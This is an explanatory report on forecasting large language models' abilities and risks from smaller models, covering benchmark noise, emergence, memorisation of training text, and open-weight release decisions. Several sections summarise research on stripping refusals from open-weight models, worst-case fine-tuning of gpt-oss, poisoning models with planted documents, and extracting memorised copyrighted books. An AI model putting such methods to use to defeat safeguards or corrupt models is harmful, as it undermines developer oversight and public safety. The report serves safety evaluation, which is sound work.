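A developer can check whether a test suits a size ladder before relying on the ladder. In *Signal and Noise*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI calculated both quantities for 30 tests. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average. A high ratio of signal to noise means real differences between models are large compared with the random movement of a single model's score.

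The researchers tested whether this ratio is useful with DataDecide, a 2025 suite by Magnusson and colleagues. Its models range from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with one model at each size for each of 25 collections of training text. Suppose a small model trained on collection A beats one trained on collection B. That ranking is correct if A also wins at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and random guessing would give 50%.

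The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between tests, while neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to it. Replacing the usual score with loss on the correct answer often improved the ratio. The table shows how this change affected ranking by 150-million-parameter models and forecasts for OLMo 2 13B from a separate ladder of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Forecast errors are percentages of the true value.

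| Test | Pairs ranked correctly: usual score | Pairs ranked correctly: loss | Forecast error: usual score | Forecast error: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
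| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |

On the two mathematics tests, ranking the pairs by the usual score was about as accurate as guessing. Models this small solve hardly any of the problems, so their scores differ mostly by luck. Their loss on the correct solution still varies with the quality of the training text. Using loss instead improved the ranking on 90% of the tests and the forecast on 73%, but it made the forecast much worse on SQuAD.

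The choice of test mattered more than the size of the small models. When the researchers used loss, models with 60 million parameters ranked 92.4% of pairs correctly on HellaSwag and 76.6% on GSM8K, close to the results at 150 million. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they ranked only 63.7% correctly.

Sixteen of MMLU's subjects, chosen for their high ratios, ranked models more reliably than the full exam, so a larger test is not always better. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints also helped on most tests.

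These results are more useful for choosing training data than for judging a release. A developer choosing between two collections of text only needs to know which is better, whereas a safety reviewer needs to know how capable the larger model will be. On HumanEval, for example, the small models ranked almost every pair correctly by loss, but the forecast for the 13B model was still nearly 8% off. The forecast errors are uncertain too, because each comes from a single target model whose own score fluctuates, and an error smaller than that fluctuation is partly luck.

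### Perplexity as a guide to behaviour

Predicting accuracy from loss makes sense only if models with the same loss behave alike, whatever their size. This largely held for the OPT checkpoints, where Xia and colleagues found that perplexity predicted behaviour better than parameter count or training compute did.

They reached this conclusion partly by following individual tokens through training. The models learned some tokens early, mostly prepositions, punctuation and other function words, and then stopped improving on them. The larger models had also learned the tokens that the 1.3B model had learned after a tenth of its training, but the smaller models were still improving on some that the 175B model had already learned. When the team plotted the results against perplexity instead of compute, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped.

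The study also shows why low loss on correct answers does not guarantee high accuracy. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy improved only as the gap between these probabilities gradually widened. Even sequences of random tokens became more predictable as models grew, probably because larger models are better at picking up the pattern of whatever text they are given.

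Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a version of task loss that accounts for the wrong answers. It was better at the second step, predicting accuracy from the measured loss, but worse overall. The error for the 7B model on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points, because the new measure varied so little between models that a small error in forecasting it caused a large error in the predicted accuracy.

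The link between perplexity and behaviour also depends on the training text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both sets of models had the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag accuracy. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. Most developers improve the training data between the ladder and the final model, so they cannot assume that the old relationship still holds.

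### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual criterion, which is that models perform no better than guessing up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Its examples of emergent abilities include multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. Many people took emergence as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

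Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
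| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a model's accuracy per token improves considerably, from 50% to 70%, its score barely changes on a test that accepts only complete answers. The score then rises by more than half the test's range as accuracy per token goes from 90% to 99%. A developer who measured accuracy per token, or loss, would have seen steady improvement throughout.

This is a good argument about forecasting, but it is less reassuring about risk. Someone who wants a working computer attack gains little from a program that is nearly right. If a harmful task requires every step to succeed, a model's usefulness for it rises as steeply as the all-or-nothing score, although measuring loss may allow the developer to anticipate the rise.

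Changing the measure does not always make a test predictable either. Bhagia and colleagues obtained their MMLU forecasts by comparing the loss on each option. They also tried the more common format, in which the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Small models mostly score near chance in this format, so there was no curve to fit. The two target models also scored near chance early in training. Their accuracy then rose rapidly on all the tests at once, at around step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B one, which suggests that they had learned the format rather than the subjects.

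The team could still forecast final MMLU accuracy in this format to within 0.4 points, but only by using checkpoints from the target models themselves, covering about the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's. This is too late to help decide whether to start training, but a developer could have the forecast several weeks before a release.

Irregular results like these are common. Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The rest showed sudden jumps, reversals, heavy noise or no trend. The set-up also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. The 39% figure depends on a strict standard, however. Lourie and colleagues counted an S-shaped rise as irregular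 because it is hard to extrapolate, but the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues is designed to fit one.

More flexible methods can reduce the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the training histories of many public models instead of assuming a fixed curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. Both averages are low, which suggests that forecasts are often good overall, but a low average doesn't show how accurate a forecast is for the one dangerous ability a reviewer may care about.

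Other researchers have tried to measure progress that ordinary scores miss. The PassUntil method has a small model attempt each problem many times, so that a success rate of one in a thousand can be distinguished from zero. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size. They used this shift to estimate the size at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

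Liu and colleagues looked for early signs in simpler skills, building 38 tasks by combining steps from 53 simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models usually learned a combined task after its parts. The team also used the models' internal representations and their progress on other tasks to predict how accuracy on an unseen combination would change during training. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average. But the team left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, many of which the models never learned, so they did not test the method on the hardest cases.

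The most recent approach makes the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models varying amounts of help, either by showing them part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. With help, small models that had solved almost nothing on their own scored above zero, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the help increased. The team fitted a single curve relating accuracy to both model size and amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast how larger models would score unaided.

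They tested this on Delphi, a ladder with twelve levels of training compute. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points off, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error by only one point. Across several model families and three difficult tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

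The main results cover only cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others did not, where ordinary forecasts are weakest. The method also needs either a correct solution to each problem or a stronger model. To supply solutions for a dangerous task, a developer would have to write instructions for carrying it out, and a stronger model may not exist if the one being forecast is the most capable yet. Still, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities, and a method of this kind would be needed when every small model scores zero.

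### When larger models do worse

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. If the fall later reverses, the scaling is U-shaped. A ladder that stops near the bottom of the U would lead a developer to forecast that a larger model will be worse at the task, when it will be better.

A well-known example is hindsight neglect, one of the inverse-scaling tasks that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed this trend and answered almost every question correctly.

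The OPT checkpoints show a similar pattern in single tokens. Xia and colleagues found a group of tokens that the 1.3B model predicted worse and worse after the first tenth of its training. Larger models also got worse at predicting them for a while but then improved, a recovery that the 1.3B model's results alone would have shown no sign of.

The team also looked for text that small models find more predictable than large ones do. Writing false statements or scrambling words did not produce any, so they generated text from words that a 125-million-parameter model rated as likely and a 30-billion-parameter model did not. The result was grammatical but made little sense. Perplexity on this text rose steadily with model size, both in OPT and in GPT-Neo, a separate family. Early in training, the 1.3B model and the smallest model both gave such text increasing probability. The 1.3B model later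 reversed this trend, but the smallest never did. The inverse trend with size is an improvement here because a good model should give nonsense a low probability, so a developer who sees a score fall should check whether a higher score on that test means a better model before worrying.

### How a small error in loss affects a safety threshold

Suppose a developer will add safeguards, or delay a release, if a model scores above 60% on a test of some dangerous ability. Suppose also that accuracy on this test depends on loss in the same way as it does on HellaSwag, for which Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve:

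Acc(L) = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

The table shows how a 5% error in task loss affects accuracy at three points on the curve. An error of 5% is realistic, since the average error in forecasting task loss across the eight tests was 5.2% for the 7B model and 6.6% for the 13B.

| True loss | True accuracy | Forecast if loss is 5% too high | Forecast if loss is 5% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
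| 1.00 | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.77 | 62% | 54% | 71% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 93% | 96% |

The two forecasts differ by at most 5 points at either end of the curve and by almost 18 points in the middle. There, one forecast falls below the 60% threshold although the true score is above it.

If the developer forecasts a loss of 0.80, the curve gives an accuracy of 56%, four points below the 60% limit. The curve reaches 60% at a loss of 0.781, so the model will exceed the limit if its true loss is just 2.4% lower than forecast. If the forecast is 5% too high, the true accuracy is 64%. For the 13B model, Bhagia and colleagues overestimated the loss by more than 2.4% on at least three of the eight tests (Social IQa, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy). Any error in the curve itself adds to the uncertainty.

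Some measures are even more sensitive. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the version of task loss that includes the wrong answers is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83% right. Nearly all of the useful range lies within that 0.04 difference, so a forecast of loss can look excellent and still be almost useless for predicting accuracy.

A developer can reduce the danger by forecasting a range of losses and converting both ends into accuracy. With a forecast loss of 0.80 and an error of 5% either way, the accuracy range is about 47% to 65%, so the model might cross the threshold. Overestimating an ability leads to some unnecessary testing or delay, but underestimating it could leave a capable model with weak protection during training and internal use, before anyone has tested the finished version.

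## Measuring how risks change with size

Loss falls steadily as models grow, but risks do not all change in the same way. Larger models reproduce more of their training text and contain more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. But the number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model hardly changes with size, and on one well-known test larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones. A developer therefore has to test separately how each risk changes with size.

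### Memorised training text

Language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. This is a problem if the passage contains someone's address or a chapter of a copyrighted book, and anyone can search the model for such passages once its weights are public.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how memorisation changes with model size in four GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. They took passages from the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI had used to train the models, and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. A passage counted as memorised if the model's continuation matched those 50 tokens exactly. The memorised share rose by 19 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters, a relationship that fitted the four sizes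 almost perfectly.

A good model can also complete some passages it has never seen, such as a list of consecutive numbers. To check for this, the team gave the same passages to the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly any better than smaller ones, so most of GPT-Neo's improvement with size was memorisation.

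The figure of 19 points per tenfold increase in size comes from a sample that the team deliberately filled with repeated passages, some occurring hundreds of times in the Pile. On that sample, the trend implies a rise of about 32 points from the smallest model to the largest. In a random sample of long passages, the share memorised rose only from 4% to 7%. Larger models memorised more in both samples, but the 19-point figure would be a very poor guide to how much ordinary training text the next model will reproduce.

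The trend also held much better within families than between them. The OPT models showed a similar pattern, but the 66-billion-parameter version memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Meta had trained OPT on text that only partly overlapped with the Pile, and had removed duplicates. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these differences explained the gap.

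Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, extended the comparison to 20 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models came from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. Their test was shorter, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation. The memorised share grew with size in a similar way in every family, but it differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, a family trained on computer code, memorised nearly 10% of the passages. OLMo 3 memorised a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same size, which the researchers attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set.

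The mix of memorised text also changed with model size. Code and other highly structured material made up most of what Pythia memorised at every size, but the share of ordinary prose rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. In OpenLLaMA, it rose from 21.9% at 3 billion to 28.1% at 13 billion. Prose is more likely than code to contain private or literary material, so the total amount of memorised text may understate how quickly memorisation of more sensitive text grows.

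Model size and training text usually change together from one product to the next. To separate their effects, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the *Hubble* models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text up to 256 times each. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more from the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable after fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect when a model was trained on more text. If a developer makes its next model larger and also trains it on more text, the two changes have opposite effects on memorisation, so the size trend alone cannot predict the result.

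Memorisation also depended on when the text appeared. In the 1-billion-parameter models, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while passages inserted in the last quarter were memorised better than those spread throughout.

A model can have a low average rate of memorization and still have memorized nearly all of a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books by prompting each model with 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The table shows how much of two books consists of passages that a model has at least a 1% chance of reproducing.

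| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so most of the difference between them on *Harry Potter* must come from something else, such as the training text or how often the model was trained on the book. Memorisation of *Sandman Slim* shows no clear trend with size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from the whole collection of books. A developer worried about a particular book or set of records therefore has to test that text directly.

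Exact copying is an all-or-nothing test, like those on which some abilities seem to appear suddenly, so a small improvement in prediction can greatly increase how often a model passes. A model that gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 87% reproduces the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%.

Training settings can reverse the apparent trend. *TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had ten times the learning rate of the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model appeared to memorise less, but *TRAP* warns that such a comparison "compares rates, not sizes".

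### Dangerous knowledge and refusals

Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test that counts harmful answers measures both the model's ability to produce them and its tendency to refuse. With open weights, a user can remove the refusals, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured dangerous knowledge and willingness to comply with dangerous requests separately in Llama 3, at five sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, at five sizes from 500 million to 72 billion. The researchers tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers recorded the option to which the model assigned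 the highest probability, so a model could not hide its knowledge by declining to answer. They tested willingness by asking openly dangerous questions, including 283 about biological weapons, and used another program to judge whether the model complied.

On the biology part of WMDP, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After the safeguards were removed, the models complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy on WMDP barely changed. The safeguards had reduced how often the models complied without removing the underlying knowledge. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

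Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capability". The next table shows why a large model that refuses can look safer than a small one. Its accuracies are close to the measured values for the smallest and largest Llama models, but the compliance rates are invented for illustration.

| | Accuracy | Compliance with safeguards | Product | Compliance without safeguards | Product |
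|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 55% | 4% | 0.02 | 95% | 0.52 |
| Large model | 85% | 2% | 0.02 | 95% | 0.81 |

With safeguards, the large model gives half as many harmful answers, and the two products are almost the same (0.022 and 0.017 before rounding). Without safeguards, the large model scores over 50% higher. In the actual experiment, the product stayed roughly constant across sizes for the original models because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. Once the safeguards were removed, the product rose with size. The researchers call the difference between the scores with and without safeguards the safety gap.

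Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, complying much more often than the other models even with its safeguards in place. Compliance depends heavily on post-training, and the Llama ladder combines models from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so there is no reason to expect compliance to change smoothly with size.

The product is a crude measure. A model that guessed at random would still get about 25% on four-option questions and, if it always complied, would score 0.25. After correcting for guesses, a rise from 55% to 85% means that the share of questions the model can answer without guessing goes from about 40% to 80%, so the product understates the relative increase. But answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure could overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering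 the dangerous questions than the harmless ones.

One of the two ways of removing safeguards also lowered the ratings of the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. The product leaves out this loss, so it probably overstates how useful the damaged small models would be. The other method had little effect on quality. The study covers only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering, though the researchers note that earlier safeguards of this kind were fairly easy to defeat.

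### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means planting documents in a model's training text to make it misbehave. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, since developers usually train them on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about the same number of documents was enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents were about 43 times rarer in the largest set than in the smallest.

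The flat trend is bad news because the extra training text gave no protection against poisoning. In the Hubble models, by contrast, training on more text did weaken memorisation of passages repeated a fixed number of times. The two experiments measured different effects, so a developer cannot assume that extra data that weakens one will also weaken the other. The poisoning experiment only went up to 13 billion parameters, far below the largest open models of 2026, but its result is a good reason not to treat a model's size as a defence against poisoning.

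### Truthfulness and resistance to attack

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on 817 questions about subjects on which some people hold false beliefs, and reported that larger models generally gave fewer true answers than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. On the multiple-choice version, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 12% lower than the 125-million-parameter one, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference because no model did significantly better than guessing.

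*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the trend to imitation. If many people repeat a misconception, a model that predicts their writing more accurately will repeat it more often, so its loss can improve while its truthfulness gets worse.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated the effect. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that the questions were collected adversarially against the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so a low score for that model was likely. But truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-2, GPT-J and T5, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain all of the effect.

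The UnifiedQA models, which were fine-tuned to answer questions, were generally more truthful than the GPT models but gave the least informative answers, and a model can avoid many false statements by saying very little. UnifiedQA is based on T5, one of the families in which truthfulness fell with size, so fine-tuning appears to have raised truthfulness without reversing that trend. Larger models also gave more informative answers, which suggests that they had more knowledge for fine-tuning to draw on. Instruction tuning rewards models for helpful answers instead of likely continuations, so the 2021 trend is a poor guide to current assistants unless someone repeats the test on them.

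A model's resistance to attack, like its persuasiveness, depends on training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested attacks on models that classify text, such as spam filters. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

During adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on examples of attacks, larger models learned from fewer examples but used more compute in total because each example took more compute to process. For example, a model ten times as large that needed half as many examples would still use about five times as much compute. At all the sizes tested, attackers could keep up with defenders by increasing their compute by a smaller proportion than defenders did. The paper suggests that defenders of larger models might eventually gain the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond its results.

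The safety-gap results from 2025 cover a different kind of attack, in which someone changes a model's weights to remove its safeguards. This worked at every size, even though larger models generally refused direct requests more reliably. A developer therefore has to specify the attack before claiming that a larger model is more robust.

### Whether small models can warn about large ones

A developer would like to know what a large model will memorise before paying to train it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to predict this with Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. They used the passages each smaller model had memorised to predict which ones the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise.

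They judged each forecast by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages on the small model's list that the large model also memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that were on the list. The table applies their results to an imaginary set of 1,000 passages memorised by the 12B model.

| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Correct warnings | Missed passages | False alarms |
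|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 197 | 803 | 9 |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 401 | 599 | 26 |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 554 | 446 | 44 |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 658 | 342 | 66 |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 795 | 205 | 104 |

The large model will almost certainly memorise any passage that a small model has memorised, but it will also memorise many that the small model has not. Someone using the 70M model to check for private records would get very few false alarms but miss four fifths of what the large model memorised.

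For safety, recall matters more. A false alarm might lead a developer to remove a harmless passage or abandon a small trial run, but a missed passage could end up in a finished model that took far more compute to train. Good recall also requires a lot of compute. The 6.9B model takes more than half as much compute to train as the 12B model and still misses a fifth of the passages. The 1.4B model takes about an eighth as much and misses nearly half.

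Some of these misses may come from random variation between runs, not from size. Biderman and colleagues had no second 12B run on the same data, so it is unclear how accurate any forecast could be.

They also tried using early checkpoints of the 12B model. Recall was only 50% after about a sixth of the training. It reached 81% after about 72% and 92% after 86%, by which time a warning would save little money. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

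A less strict test of memorisation might give an earlier warning. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked memorisation in Pythia token by token. Much of it happened before step 20,000 of 143,000, well before the models could reproduce the full 32 tokens that count as a memorised passage. Tracking partial memorisation made prediction possible much earlier. But *Position* (2026), which argues for more research into how models change during training, still lists predicting which specific passages a large model will memorise as an open problem.

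Small models are more useful for predicting broad patterns. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that the overall pattern of memorisation in Pythia 12B was predictable from the 410M model, though less so from the two smallest models. *Shared Path* (2025) found that the languages a small model memorised most tended to be the ones larger models memorised most, with correlations of at least 0.71. A developer could use a small model to decide which parts of the training text need closer inspection, but not to certify that a particular passage is safe.

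Some patterns do not appear in small models. Biderman and colleagues found a link between Pythia's accuracy and the frequency of terms in its training text, but it emerged only after training step 65,000 and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, a developer who tested only the smaller models would not learn that term frequency affected it.

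Forecasts of dangerous abilities are still at an early stage. Wu and Wei's 2026 study forecast a monitoring tool's error across model sizes, not a model's ability to cause harm. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggested using hints to anticipate dangerous abilities, but the clearest demonstration of their method was a forecast of school mathematics scores. The safety-gap experiments measured hazardous knowledge at five sizes per model family, and these data could be used to forecast dangerous abilities, but the experiments did not test such a forecast.

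In those data, WMDP accuracy rose consistently with size and changed little when the safeguards were removed, while compliance varied with post-training. This suggests that a developer planning an open-weight release could forecast knowledge from smaller models and assume that someone will be able to make the finished model comply. This estimate would be cautious, but more reliable than predicting how often the next model will refuse.

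Even the forecast of knowledge would have limits. Between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, Llama's accuracy on the biology questions rose by about 11.5 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, it would reach 100% at about 20 times the size of the largest model, so the curve must flatten before then. Once it does, the test would no longer distinguish between models, even if their ability to help with a real project kept growing.

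### Errors to look for

The two Hubble sizes can show that the larger model memorises more, but not whether the increase is steady, slowing or sudden. Comparing only two sizes can also suggest the wrong direction. When Cooper and colleagues tested a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* on the Llama 1 models, the second-largest model was the most likely to reproduce it. Someone comparing only the top two sizes could have concluded that memorisation falls as models grow. Testing more passages makes this mistake less likely, but the developer still needs several sizes to see the shape of the trend.

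A score that stays near zero or 100% across model sizes may reflect the limits of the test. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smaller model produced too few exact copies for a stable comparison, so the researchers instead measured how much of the generated text overlapped with the original. The Hubble team had the same problem with Wikipedia passages inserted four times. They found significant memorisation when they measured loss, but not when they measured exact copying. The Hubble models also answered some of the inserted test questions so well that accuracy could hardly rise, and the team therefore used loss to compare them.

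**Weak elicitation of the larger model can hide a size trend.** Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. With 50 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the passages in the sample that Carlini and colleagues had filled with repeated text. With 450 tokens, it reproduced 65%. If a developer used long prompts for the small models but short ones for the largest to save money, the trend could disappear.

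The measured risk also depends on whether near matches count. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% were extractable if small differences were allowed, so an exact-match test would have missed nearly half of the extractable passages.

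Large models are especially likely to be tested less thoroughly because they are expensive and awkward to run. In the safety-gap study, the researchers could not run the 405-billion-parameter Llama on their hardware with their standard tools. They removed the safeguards from a compressed copy instead, and could apply only one of the two methods they had used on the smaller models. The largest model still had the highest accuracy.

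A model that refuses harmful requests may still be able to fulfill them once its safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found little testing of models without safeguards in what developers had published by July 2025. Alibaba reported that Qwen2.5 rarely complied with harmful requests, but it apparently had not tried to defeat the refusals. Meta said it had assessed weapons risks for its Llama models but did not publish its methods or results. The researchers found no safety evaluations from DeepSeek of its models.

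A low compliance rate is relevant to a hosted service, where the developer controls the model and can add filters. An open-weight release needs a second measurement, taken after the safeguards have been removed, at every size the developer compares. The developer can also fine-tune its own release candidate to find out how dangerous someone intent on misuse could make it.

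## Deciding whether to publish the next model

A developer approaching a release has forecasts from its smaller models and test scores from the finished one. It still has to decide how high the scores may be and what to compare them with. The decision has six steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest:

1. Name the harms the model might make easier, precisely enough to test for them.
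2. Test the candidate without its safeguards.
3. Estimate what a misuser could add through further training, extra tools or repeated attempts.
4. Choose the comparison, which may be a fixed limit or what people can already do with available models.
5. Allow for error in the measurements.
6. Choose the channel: open weights, a hosted service, access for selected partners, or no release.

### Naming the harms and testing without safeguards

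Testing a model for risk requires specific scenarios, because a description like "helps with cyberattacks" fits any model that can write code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) assesses Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter programming model, and starts from two cyberattack scenarios. In the first, a model carries out every step of a break-in to a well-protected corporate network without human help. In the second, it finds critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can fix them. Meta also has two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people of low or moderate skill get medium-impact weapons, and in the other, highly skilled people get high-impact biological weapons.

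Nobody can safely run these scenarios, so developers test smaller tasks that an attacker would have to complete. For cyberattacks, Meta used multiple-choice questions, 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, 10 virtual machines to break into and 12 private exercises in exploiting flaws in compiled programs. Meta acknowledges that none of these reproduces a company's network with defenders watching it. A model that fails most of these tasks probably can't carry out a whole attack. A high score is harder to interpret, because an attack can still fail at a step that nobody tested.

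Developers should run these tests on the candidate without its safeguards, because the safety-gap experiments showed that people who download a model can remove its refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that a developer cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

Refusals can also distort a test without anyone noticing. In Meta's experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a comparison model, sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking puzzle but did not carry out the steps. The report suggests this may be partly why it solved none of the hard puzzles.

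### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but someone who wants to misuse it could also train it to do more. OpenAI studied this before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It released both sizes, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. They are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token, and the larger has 117 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active.

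Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with money, data and expertise in training models who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which removed most of its refusals. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For security, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a programming environment where it could run commands and see the results. Both kinds of training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

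The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a strong OpenAI model available only as a hosted service, and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. It did worse than o3 in both areas, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a High model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to create a known threat. Compared with the other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

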